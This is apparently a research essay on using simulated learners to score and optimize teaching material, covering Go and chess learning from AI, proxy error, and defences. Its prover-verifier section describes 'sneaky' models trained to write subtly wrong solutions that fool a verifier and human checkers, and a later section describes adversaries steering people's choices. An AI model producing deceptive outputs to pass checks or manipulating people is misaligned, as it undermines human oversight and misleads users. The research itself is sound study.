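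*Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri) came closer to testing a filter. Participants managed a virtual kitchen, assigning tasks to workers. An algorithm compared recorded human play with the best possible play and chose the short tip that would do most to close the gap. In randomized experiments, these tips improved people's performance more than tips chosen in simpler ways. Because the comparison groups also received tips, the result is evidence about the selection method as well as the value of having a tip at all. Participants also combined the tips with their own experience to find further improvements, which a prediction would miss if it assumed they only followed the tip.

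The algorithm started from records of people playing the same game, which showed the mistakes people were making, whereas AlphaZero's student could show only the mistakes of a partly trained AlphaZero.

In Ai and colleagues' Island Game, the explanation of the three-move rule did harm. If the people who read it had still improved a little through practice, the explanation would have looked like a success in a test without a comparison group, such as the grandmasters'. The explanation of the two-move rule did help, so people who can learn one of a machine's strategies may not be able to learn another.

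### Teachers that model their students

Instead of filtering strategies with a fixed student, the teacher can build up a model of its particular learner. Liu and Wu (2026) did this in *Teaching the Harness*, with one language model as the teacher and another as the student. The student, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ran in software that gave it tools and limited it to ten rounds of action per task. Many of its failures came from that limit. For example, it might be capable of restocking a warehouse but run out of rounds because it checked the items one at a time.

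The teacher, Claude Sonnet 5, went through four rounds of the following steps:

- It recorded which tasks the student passed and failed, and formed hypotheses about why.
- It tested the hypotheses by varying one thing at a time, such as the number of items in the warehouse. If the student did worse as the number grew, it was probably running out of actions.
- It wrote short instructions to deal with the problem, such as fetching all the stock levels in a single query.
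- The system kept the instructions only if the student did better with them than without them on one to four practice tasks.

Liu and Wu compared this with a teacher that wrote instructions in the same format, and passed them through the same practice tasks, but learned from its own failed attempts and had no model of the student. The table shows the average share of new tasks the student completed over four runs:

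| Instructions | All tasks | Warehouse tasks | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 70.8% | 80.2% |
| From the teacher without a student model | 81.0% | 76.0% | 86.5% |
| From the teacher with a student model | 86.5% | 86.5% | 84.4% |

Modelling the student helped overall in every run, by between 0.8 and 10 points. It helped most where failures depended on how this student used its limited actions, and not at all in arithmetic, where the student mainly needed the right formula.

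When the researchers gave the teacher a deliberately false profile of the student, none of the 48 sets of instructions it wrote passed the practice tasks. The two lessons about high and low numbers illustrate the same danger of teaching from an incorrect model of the student. Here, the practice tasks caught the problem because the real student took them. A filter that uses a stand-in lacks this protection because the stand-in would take the tasks instead of the student.

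It is debatable whether the student learned anything, because its weights never changed and the software supplied the relevant instructions again with every new task. A shop assistant who restocks correctly while reading a list of steps may not manage it without the list, so a person should be tested without the notes. The study also had no human students. The student must attempt the same practice tasks repeatedly with different instructions and forget each attempt in between, which a person can't do.

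Liu and Wu tested whether lessons chosen for one learner suit another by swapping DeepSeek-V4-Flash's instructions with those written for Gemini-3.8-Flash. Each model did better with its own. If lessons lose some of their value between two language models working through the same software, there is reason to expect them to lose some between a chess network and a grandmaster.

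## Which human the stand-in should represent

A learnability score has a definite value only once someone specifies the *reference observer*, the particular person or group that the stand-in represents. Club players, for example, might have gained nothing from the chess puzzles that Schut and colleagues gave to world champions. Even with Maia, which can imitate players of many strengths, someone has to choose the rating.

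Suppose three observers study three artifacts and take tests on unseen cases before and after each one. The table shows their gains in percentage points (the numbers are invented):

| Artifact | Novice | Expert | Expert with an AI assistant | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 5 | 8.3 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5.0 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 30 | 11.0 | 0 |

The novice should study A, the expert B, and the assisted expert C. C has the highest average gain. B has the lowest, but its smallest gain is larger than the smallest from A or C. Even if the stand-ins predicted all nine gains exactly, the choice of which artifact to keep would still depend on whose gains count.

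The points may not be comparable either, because the same increase in skill adds fewer points to a score that is already high. If the observers take different tests, their gains are even harder to compare.

### Novices and experts

Novices are easy to recruit, so if the stand-in represents a novice, researchers can check its scores against real results. Another argument for using novices is weaker, because artifact A teaches a novice but not the expert, perhaps because the expert already knows the material. This contradicts the argument's premise that everyone can learn from an artifact if a person with no background can.

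A novice's zero for artifact C is also ambiguous, because C may be far beyond the novice, or the novice may lack one prerequisite that a week with artifact B would supply. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term *zone of proximal development* for what a learner can't yet do alone but can do with help from someone more capable. He expected children to be able to do alone tomorrow what they can do with help today. Finding this zone requires testing the learner with and without help, so the novice's zero doesn't show whether C lies just outside the zone or far from it.

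Explanations that help novices can hinder experts, which psychologists call the *expertise reversal effect*. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Worked Examples*, Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001) taught trade apprentices to write programs for relay circuits. Inexperienced apprentices learned more by studying worked examples than by solving problems. As they gained experience, the advantage disappeared and then reversed.

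McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) found a similar pattern with biology texts in *Are Good Texts Always Better?* Pupils who knew little biology learned more from a text that spelled out every connection, while those who knew more did better on questions testing deeper understanding after reading a text with gaps. A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues, *A Cornerstone of Adaptivity*, found that learners with little prior knowledge did about half a standard deviation better with more assistance, while those with more knowledge did about 0.4 standard deviations better with less.

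The usual explanation is that novices need the extra steps, while experts waste effort reconciling them with what they already know. Experts may also think harder when they have to fill the gaps themselves. Either way, a learnability score depends on the artifact's presentation as well as its underlying idea. A stand-in for novices would give a heavily annotated version of AlphaZero's games a higher score than the bare moves, though a grandmaster might learn less from the annotated version.

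The case for representing experts is that they can learn things nobody else can yet and then pass them on. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes a go opening move that had become popular in the late 1980s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 the great player Go Seigen called it poor, and it soon vanished from professional play. This supports the premise that experts spread knowledge, but they could spread mistaken opinions the same way.

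A stand-in for experts is hard to check because experts are scarce, as the trial with four grandmasters showed. Experts' habits can also affect their scores. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong chess players positions with a familiar solution and a shorter, less familiar one, and the familiar solution often kept the players from seeing the shorter one. An expert may therefore score low because an artifact conflicts with what the expert is used to, even if a less experienced player could learn from it.

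### An expert with an AI assistant

According to *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… ‘AI 스승’에 대국 공부*, an article in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, many Go professionals now analyse their games with programs such as KataGo, and a long-standing study group has lost its base. A stand-in for an expert who studies without such programs would represent a way of studying that is dying out.

The objection is that an assisted person may perform well without learning. To find out, researchers need to test people both with and without the assistant, before and after they study the artifact. For artifact C, the results might be:

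| | Before studying C | After studying C | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Without the assistant | 40% | 42% | 2 points |

Only the second row measures what the person has learned. The first row measures what the person and the assistant can do together, which is the right measure if the assistant will always be available. Comparing the unassisted score before studying with the assisted score afterward would show a gain of 40 points, but 10 of those points come from help the assistant could already give before the person studied the artifact.

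Two experiments have measured how people perform with an AI tool and then without it. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practice sessions in mathematics. Some had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some had a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and the rest had only their course materials. During practice, the chatbot group scored 48% higher than the students without AI, and the hint group scored 127% higher. In an exam where no one had AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without it, while the hint group did about as well as those students.

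Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards without AI, compared with 67% for the others. Those who asked the assistant conceptual questions did better than those who let it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so those who asked questions may simply have been keener to learn.

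These results contradict Vygotsky's expectation, at least for an assistant that gives answers. The hint version shows that even a very large gain during practice can leave no detectable gain afterwards. Both experiments tested learners who were new to the material, so they don't show how much an expert would retain.

### Go professionals as a single observer

Professional Go players study with programs but play official games without them, so their games show what they have retained. Researchers can also use the game records to treat the whole profession, over many years, as one observer.

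Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position and estimate the chance of winning after each of the two:

**decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)**

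If KataGo's move gives a 54% chance of winning and the player's gives 51%, the player scores 97. Average quality changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017.

The researchers also marked the *novel move* in each game, the first one that made the sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the database. After 2016, players reached this point sooner. The regression implies the following average quality, relative to ordinary moves before the superhuman programs:

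| | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 points |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 points |

Novel moves used to be worse than other moves but are now almost as good. However, each game has only one novel move, so these moves directly account for only about 3% of the total improvement over 60 moves. A good novel move might also improve the moves after it, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

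Hughes and colleagues cite this study to support their claim that people can learn from AlphaGo and so win more often against it. The study contains no games between humans and AlphaGo. It shows that the opening moves professionals play against each other have improved, as measured by KataGo.

An earlier study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), helps to identify what the players learned from. It evaluated 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals with a similar measure, based on the program Leela Zero. After AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, players could study its moves but had to guess the reasons for them, and their own moves barely improved. Leela Zero, released in October 2017, let them see a program's candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the predicted continuation. After that, their moves improved markedly, though only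 in each player's first 50 moves.

Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where players had little access to these programs. Players in service showed almost no significant improvement. This is useful evidence that the programs mattered, but service also cut players off from tournaments and other professionals, so access to the programs wasn't the only difference.

Anyone assessing AlphaGo's moves in early 2017 would have concluded that professionals could hardly learn from them. The review *Computers and chess masters* reports another analysis, in which the gain passed half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release and levelled off at about two points in less than two years. If the stand-in represents a community, the score therefore depends on how long one waits before measuring and on what tools people have for studying the artifact.

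The size of the effect is also in dispute. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (TuesdayBornWhale, 2025), a blog post by a competitive Go player, argues that the 2023 data show only a minimal effect on human performance. A gain of 0.6 points of win rate on each of a player's 30 opening moves could add up to 18 points against an opponent who hadn't improved. But KataGo's estimates assume that both sides keep playing at its own level. The Korean professionals lost an average of 3.5 points per move, so a small lead from the opening could easily disappear. Openings may have improved a lot by KataGo's standards without making much difference to who wins.

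Ratings can't show how much professional Go players have learned, because they compare players with each other and everyone may have improved together. A fixed opponent would be a better measure. Lantz reports in *go lives* that the Korean player Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one in 2026, with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The result is impressive, but three games by one player can't show how much the whole profession has learned.

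Even among professionals, the answer depends on the players and the measure. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied standard patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner of the board. By 2021, the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. The researchers suggest that the best players learn more because the programs don't explain their moves, and only the best can work out the reasons.

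In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023), the same researchers found that move *quality* improved more among less skilled professionals. The two findings are compatible, because weaker players had more room to improve and could have done so without adopting the new patterns as eagerly. Neither study included novices.

### Whether the players understood or memorized

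Players could have improved by memorizing the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways:

- They removed the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the rest still rose.
- They looked at later opening moves. By move 21, 99% of games had left every recorded sequence, yet quality also rose from move 21 to move 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent's first departure from KataGo's preferred moves, where a memorized sequence would no longer apply. These replies improved too.
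- They examined only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Such moves still came earlier in games than before.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, dated just before the superhuman programs appeared. Novel moves still came earlier after 2016, so players weren't just repeating sequences from those games.

These tests are good evidence that players don't only recite whole openings. They are weaker evidence of understanding, because a player can memorize a pattern for part of the board, such as a corner, and play it in a game whose full sequence of moves is new. A player whose move differs from KataGo's choice may also have copied another program's choice, or a move that KataGo rated almost as highly.

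Choi and colleagues found signs of this kind of copying. The most popular pattern after 2017 had hardly appeared before, and its share quickly reached 18.7%. A concentration index, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on the later stages of the game, where preparation is less useful.

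Beheim's study of 118,348 games since 1600 seems to show a smaller change. The mix of first and second moves shifted sharply in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its earlier level. This measure compares each year with the one before, so a permanent switch to new openings would also produce a single spike. Still, Beheim found no major new families of openings, so most of the convergence that Choi and colleagues found must come from later moves.

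Shin, Kim and Kim concluded that players benefited from seeing the programs' reasoning. The blogger Karlsson doubts this, because players seem to use the software mostly to find the moves where their chance of winning dropped. He suggests that they may have learned just from seeing the programs' moves, and that reasoning may even have held them back. We can't tell from the 2017 release which explanation is right, because it gave players both the evaluations and unlimited moves for any position they chose.

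Go players seem to understand programs' moves only partly. An official of the Korean Go association told Segye Ilbo that players often abandon a program's line at some point because they can't fully follow it. Ryu Dong-wan, a professional who trains about 30 young players, said in a 2026 interview with Kyunghyang Shinmun (*류동완 4단이 말하는 ‘AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래’*) that pupils need to understand why a program plays a move. He warned that those who rely on programs before they have the basics may end up solving only problems they already know.

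If players are scored on unseen cases, a memorized pattern counts as learning if it works in new positions. Understanding the pattern matters more if their job is to notice when it doesn't work.

### Combining observers

A rule for combining scores is needed only when several people must share one artifact. Giving each person a different artifact (A to the novice, B to the expert and C to the assisted expert) produces an average gain of 18.3 points, compared with 11 if everyone gets C.

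**The average** favours C in the example only because it gives the three observers equal weight. In an audience of novices and assisted experts, A does better than C once novices make up more than five-ninths. An average can also be high when a few people gain a lot and many gain nothing.

**The minimum** favours B because everyone learns something from it. But one person who learns nothing brings an artifact's minimum to zero, even if that person already knew everything it teaches. Adding one such person for B would leave all three artifacts with a minimum of zero. Applying the minimum to people's final performance avoids this, because someone who already knows the material still does well.

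If the stand-in represents **a named overseer**, only that person's results determine the choice. If that person is the unassisted expert, the choice is B, however much others would gain from A or C.

In entertainment, people can choose for themselves and leave when they are bored, so an average weighted by the size of each audience makes more sense than a minimum. A company could also count how many kinds of player gain at least, say, 4 points. B would reach that threshold for all three kinds, A for two and C for one, though learning is only part of what players want.

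A teacher usually cares about what pupils can do later without help. If the assisted expert kept only 2 of the 30 points from C without the assistant, C's average would fall from 11 to 1.7, and C would rank last even if the expert retained nothing from A or B. A teacher who wants nobody to fall behind could give extra weight to the weakest pupils, which is less extreme than letting one pupil veto a lesson.

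Hughes and colleagues argue that to oversee a system, people must at least partly understand the significance of what it produces. The overseer's final level of understanding matters more than the gain, since a rise from 10% to 40% may still leave most problems unnoticed. With several overseers, the way their scores are combined should depend on how they work. If any one of them can stop a dangerous artifact, the best score matters, because only one person needs to understand it. The worst score matters when each is solely responsible for a different part of the system.

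An overseer who always works with an assistant can reasonably take the test with it, but the test should include cases where the assistant is wrong. Otherwise, an overseer could score high by accepting whatever the assistant recommends. The scores also need updating as the overseer learns. After studying B, the same expert would gain little from seeing it again, but might be ready to learn much more from C.

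## Optimizing artifacts against a learner model

Once developers have decided whom a stand-in represents, they can keep the artifacts it scores highest or train a generator to produce high-scoring ones. The score is then a target as well as a measurement. *Proxy error* is the difference between a stand-in's score for an artifact and what real people would learn from it. An artifact can score highly because it teaches well or because proxy error inflates its score, so selecting the highest-scoring artifacts will yield some of both.

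### Choosing the best of many

Suppose the stand-in's scores and people's gains are jointly normal with a correlation of r, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. An artifact with a score of s then has an expected human gain of r × s. If the stand-in scores N artifacts and someone keeps the best one,

**expected human gain = r × expected maximum of N standard normal values**

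The expected maximum score is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean for 100 artifacts and 3.85 for 10,000. With r = 0.5, the expected human gain from the top-scoring artifact is 1.25 and 1.93 standard deviations above the mean, respectively. If artifacts teach people 5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 4, the best of 100 should teach about 10 points and the best of 10,000 about 13. Taking the scores at face value would give estimates of about 15 and 20.

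Selecting artifacts by their scores still helps, even though the learner model overstates the improvement over an average artifact twofold. Multiplying the scores by r corrects this. The highest-scoring of 100 artifacts would still be worse than an average one about 8% of the time. Improving the model can also help more than generating more artifacts. With 100 artifacts, raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 helps about as much as generating four or five times as many.

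### When a bigger search makes the choice worse

These results depend on errors that follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Suppose instead that one artifact in 1,000 has a fault that gives it a score 6 standard deviations above average, whatever people would learn from it. With r = 0.5 for all the other artifacts, the expected human gains are:

| Artifacts scored | Normal errors | With the rare fault |
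|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

Among 10,000 artifacts, at least one almost certainly has the fault, and the search selects it, so the search does no better than choosing at random. But the fault lowers the correlation across all artifacts only from 0.50 to 0.49, so someone who checked the stand-in on a few hundred random artifacts would probably not notice it.

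A learner model that is accurate on familiar artifacts can also be wrong about unfamiliar ones. In Bayesian knowledge tracing without forgetting, every extra exercise raises expected mastery. Even if the model's parameters came from sessions of 20 exercises, a program that maximized this estimate might set 300 in a row, and most pupils would give up. When Rachatasumrit and colleagues simulated students who never forgot, those students learned facts best from extra examples, so a designer who optimized lessons for them would have removed the practice that people needed.

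### A puzzle set that teaches only the network

A generator that learns from its scores can find errors that random sampling would almost always miss. Suppose it makes sets of 20 chess puzzles, each about whether a certain sacrifice works, and a set's score is how much a student network improves on further puzzles made in the same way. The network receives the positions of the pieces and a count of the moves since the last capture or pawn move, which matters for a rule about draws. A printed diagram shows the pieces but not this count.

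If the counter is even whenever the sacrifice works and odd whenever it doesn't, the network can get the answer from the counter, and its accuracy might rise from 50% to 98%. People see only the pieces, so they would stay at 50% if the sacrifices shared no idea.

A set of 20 random counters would follow such a pattern about once in 500,000 attempts. But each counter that fits the pattern makes the cue slightly more reliable and may raise the score, so a generator that keeps every change that raises the score could complete the pattern in ten changes or fewer.

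Testing the network on new puzzles wouldn't expose the problem if the new puzzles had the same pattern. Changing the counters while leaving the pieces alone would expose it, but someone would have to suspect the counters to try that. Schut and colleagues' chess filter was less vulnerable, because its positions came from AlphaZero's own games and nobody altered them to raise the student network's score.

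Language models can also supply the score. He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill (2024), in *Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments*, propose this because human learning is hard to model. They ask a language model to act as an educational expert and judge how much a piece of instruction would help students. A generator trained on such judgments might learn to write what the judge rates highly, whether or not it helps students. This is a concern because, in the trial by Ai, Langer and colleagues, language models gave high ratings to generated explanations that had no detectable benefit for people over self-learning.

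### Teaching policies in simulation and in class

Education researchers faced this problem decades before language models, when they optimized *teaching policies*, which are rules for choosing a student's next activity based on the student's answers so far. Researchers typically fit a student model to old records, search for the policy that teaches the simulated students most, and then test it on real students.

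Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017), in *Robust Evaluation Matrix*, warn that this can greatly flatter a new policy if the same model both produces the policy and evaluates it. Their remedy is to test each policy on several student models. With invented test scores, the matrix might look like this:

| Simulated students | Usual order | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used to design policy A | 50% | 70% | 58% |
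| A model with forgetting | 50% | 48% | 56% |
| A neural knowledge tracer | 50% | 44% | 55% |

Policy B is the safer choice, even though its predicted results are lower, because Policy A probably exploits errors in the first simulation's learner model. Someone who ran only that simulation would rank Policy A highest.

The researchers had learned this from their own fractions tutor. A single student model had predicted that their adaptive policy would beat the usual order, but real students did about equally well with both. The researchers later used the matrix to choose a simple policy for a second experiment. Several models predicted that it would help, but again there was no significant difference. The researchers then found that these students differed considerably from the ones in their old data, and that the problems came in a different order. All the models were based on that old data,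 so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

By the end of 2018, researchers had compared optimized policies with other ways of ordering lessons in about 40 controlled experiments. In 21 of them, an optimized policy significantly beat every alternative on at least one measure. An alternative was clearly better in only one experiment, and that alternative used a more sophisticated model of memory.

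How well optimized policies worked depended heavily on what they arranged. For independent facts, such as foreign vocabulary, they outperformed the comparison policies in 11 of 14 experiments. The two experiments that found no difference both used a model that left out forgetting, so it couldn't predict when a word needed repeating. When policies chose between kinds of activity, such as studying a worked example or solving a problem, they did better in four of ten experiments and helped only the weaker students in four more. When topics depended on each other, as in most school subjects, no experiment found a clear advantage for optimized policies.

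One explanation is that psychologists understand the memory of single facts better than the learning of connected topics, so the vocabulary models had smaller errors for the optimization to exploit. The vocabulary was also usually new to the students, which left more room for improvement. Of the 24 experiments that found some benefit, 17 compared the policy only with a random order or another weak alternative. Beating a random order shows that order matters, but not that the optimized order is better than a good teacher's. Only 3 of the 15 experiments in real classrooms found a clear overall advantage.

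### Solutions that a smaller model can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model, the *prover*, to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the *verifier*, could check. The verifier was a stand-in for people, and the solutions did become easier for people to check. "Legibility" in the title means how easily someone can tell whether a solution is correct, not how clearly a movement reveals its goal.

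Each round of training has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It trains on solutions from earlier provers to problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, it earns them for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier scores highly.

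For example, a helpful solution that scores 0.6 above the average for its batch earns 0.6 if it is correct and −0.6 if it is wrong. Any solution that scores below average earns −1. The next verifier trains partly on the new solutions, including those that fooled the previous verifier.

The researchers then gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. As a prover trained only to get answers right, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. When a prover trained with the verifier, the contractors judged its helpful solutions faster and more accurately from round to round. By the end, these solutions were as easy to check as those from before training, and many more of them were correct. However, this prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness.

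The sneaky solutions' success against the model also carried over to people. In later rounds their errors became subtler, such as translating the problem's words into the wrong equation, and the contractors caught fewer of them. This result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed.

Both results make sense if the small model and the contractors share some strengths and weaknesses. Coherent steps help both, and a subtle error can mislead both. The move counter in the chess puzzles, by contrast, would help only the network. Optimization affects people when it uses a strength or weakness they share with the learner model.

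Using known answers to reward the prover also mattered. In another version, the prover's reward was the verifier's score, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers call this "iterative goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. In each round, they trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, then retrained the verifier on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. Over the rounds, verifiers generally became harder to fool, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly. This comparison comes from another flawed pilot, so it may have missed an improvement.

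The verifier's size also mattered. The main experiment used a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were often correct but also hard to read. The best stand-in for a person was therefore the mid-sized verifier, although the researchers say that better training settings might have helped at both extremes.

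The contractors were checking solutions, and nobody tested whether reading them made the contractors better at mathematics. The experiment is evidence that optimization against a small model can carry over to people, but not that it can produce better lessons.

### Steering people through a model of their choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a small recurrent network to model how people learn from rewards by predicting their next choices in a simple task. They then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to push the network's choices in a chosen direction. Finally, they tested the adversary on new people.

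In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and each choice either earned a small reward or didn't. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session, but tried to make people prefer one target square. It gave early rewards on the target, then placed rewards on the other square when the person was unlikely to choose it, so that those rewards counted towards the 25 without the person receiving them.

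The researchers fitted the network to 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. They also trained an adversary against simulated players that used Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards. Without any steering, each square would get about 50% of choices:

| Adversary trained against | Tested on | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Model of people | Model of people | 76.4% |
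| Model of people | New people | 70% |
| Model of people | Model of Q-learning players | 55.2% |
| Model of Q-learning players | Q-learning players | 73.4% |
| Model of Q-learning players | Model of people | 58.1% |

Real people showed about three-quarters of the predicted bias above 50%. Most of the effect disappeared when the adversary was paired with the wrong kind of learner, even though both kinds learned from the same rewards. An optimizer with the wrong learner model can therefore look almost as successful in its own simulation as one with the right model.

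Two other tasks gave similar results. In one, people had to press a key for common symbols and hold back for rare ones. The adversary changed only the timing of the rare symbols, and people made 11.7 errors on average in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the timing was random. In the other, people invested money with the program, which decided how much to return. One version was built to earn as much as possible, and it did so by returning a lot at first and then much less. Another was built to equalize earnings, and it left a smaller gap than random repayments did. The same method can help people or exploit them, depending on its objective.

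In the two-square task, people learned something false from what they saw, since both squares held the same number of rewards. The adversary would have counted as a success under a stand-in that tracked only whether people's choices became more predictable.

The Choice Engineering Competition invited academics to steer people in a similar task, with 100 choices and 25 rewards on each side. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* set out the rules. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein ran the competition to find out whether mathematical models of choice would steer people better than general psychological principles. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), they concluded that the modelling approach was the most successful.

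In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same competition. They based their algorithm on the idea that people like regularity. It placed rewards on the target at steadily growing intervals and broke off the pattern if the person tried the other side. Of 3,521 participants in all, those assigned to this algorithm chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than under any other entry. The lessons may differ because some entries fixed their rewards in advance, while this one responded to each choice.

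The people it steered most found fewer rewards. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 on average, and the rest found 24.6. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete. Nothing in such a model would lead an optimizer to try a regular pattern, so the optimizer could miss an artifact that affects people strongly, as well as choose ones that don't affect them.

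### How well the defences work

**Using several learner models** helps if they make different mistakes. Averaging four models, each with r = 0.5, raises the correlation to 0.76 if their errors are independent, but only to 0.53 if their errors correlate at 0.8. In the chess example, a second network that also received the counter would make the same mistake, while one that received only the pieces would reveal it. The fractions tutor shows that shared errors are a real danger.

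**Penalizing unfamiliar artifacts** keeps the optimizer near the learner model's training data. The evidence for this is mixed. Dragan and Srinivasa limited how far a robot could exaggerate its movements, which prevented the confusion that extreme paths caused. But Kirchner and colleagues used a small penalty for moving away from the original model in all their training, and one run still produced unintelligible solutions, so a weak penalty isn't enough. A strong penalty could rule out the unfamiliar strategies that make AlphaZero worth studying. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their network small to limit errors on unfamiliar inputs, but didn't compare it with a larger one.

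**Refitting on new human data** corrects the learner model where the optimizer has just exploited it. Dezfouli and colleagues propose repeating this until people behave as predicted, and conjecture that it will often work, but they didn't try it. The prover-verifier experiments support the idea only indirectly, because retraining made the verifier harder to fool but used known answers and no human judgments. The goodharting runs suggest that a model can become harder to fool without getting better at predicting people.

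Tutoring software can also optimize its teaching without a learner model. Schmucker (2025) describes using multi-armed bandits, algorithms that try different teaching choices on real students and gradually favour the ones that work. The optimizer then has no simulated student to exploit, but the method requires many students, some of whom will get the worse lessons while the algorithm compares them. The software could still optimize the wrong result, such as success on the next exercise instead of a later test.

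The strongest case is for **testing the top-ranked artifacts on people**, because this measures the gain directly. Suppose the stand-in picks the top 20 of 10,000 artifacts, its predictions correlate with people's actual gains at r = 0.5 with normally distributed errors, and researchers test all 20 on people. If the tests were perfectly accurate, the artifact that tested best would have an expected gain of about 3.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.93 for the artifact the stand-in ranked first. If the noise in each test were as large as the real differences that the stand-in failed to predict, the expected gain would still be about 2.7.

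Human tests also protect against the rare fault. Among 10,000 artifacts, about ten would have the fault, and these would take half of the 20 places. Accurate tests would reject most of them, so the winner's expected gain would still be about 3.0, compared with zero without the tests. But a generator that had learned to produce the fault could fill all 20 places. The tests would then show only that the search had failed, as Liu and Wu's practice tasks did for the instructions written from a false profile of the student.

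Researchers should test the finalists against the best existing lessons, because so many optimized teaching policies have been compared only with a random order. They should then test the winner on a new group of people, because the highest score in a noisy test usually reflects luck as well as quality.

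## How to tell whether a stand-in is good enough

A stand-in can be good enough for one job but not for another. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* treats evaluating teaching content mainly as simulating performance, meaning success rates and typical errors at one point in time. That suits sorting exam questions by difficulty, but choosing lessons requires knowing how much people will learn from them.

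The table lists five tests, each closer than the last to what a learnability score claims. It also gives a stand-in that passes each test, at least in part, and explains why it fails the next one:

| Test | Stand-in that passes | Why it fails the next test |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction:** it predicts behaviour that its developers held out of training | Acquaye and colleagues' simulated mathematics class, for question difficulty | Its most common wrong answers matched real pupils' little more often than chance |
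| **Errors:** it makes human kinds of mistakes | SimStudent with only general prior knowledge | Apprentice Learner agents, built on the same design, improved about twice as fast as students |
| **Learning curve:** it improves with practice as people do | Bayesian knowledge tracing, fitted to a class | It has no learning rate for material unlike any in its records |
| **Unfamiliar artifacts:** it stays humanlike on new machine-made material | Maia, in part | Its play never changes, so it has no gains to rank |
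| **Ranking:** it ranks artifacts by learning gain as people do | None so far, for machine-made artifacts | – |

The tests don't form a strict hierarchy. Bayesian knowledge tracing predicts only right and wrong answers, so the error test doesn't apply to it. MacLellan's agents began with unrealistically little knowledge, yet they still predicted which of two practice orders was better. For scoring artifacts, the ranking test matters most. The others are easier to run, and they help explain why a stand-in ranks artifacts badly.

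### Predicting a person and behaving like one

The language model Centaur does very well on the prediction test. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

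The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialized psychological models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. This means Centaur typically gave about 64% probability to the choice a person made, while the specialized models gave 57%. It also predicted choices better than a specialized model did when a familiar task had a new story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships. Centaur beat the original Llama on logical reasoning, which the researchers had left out of the training data.

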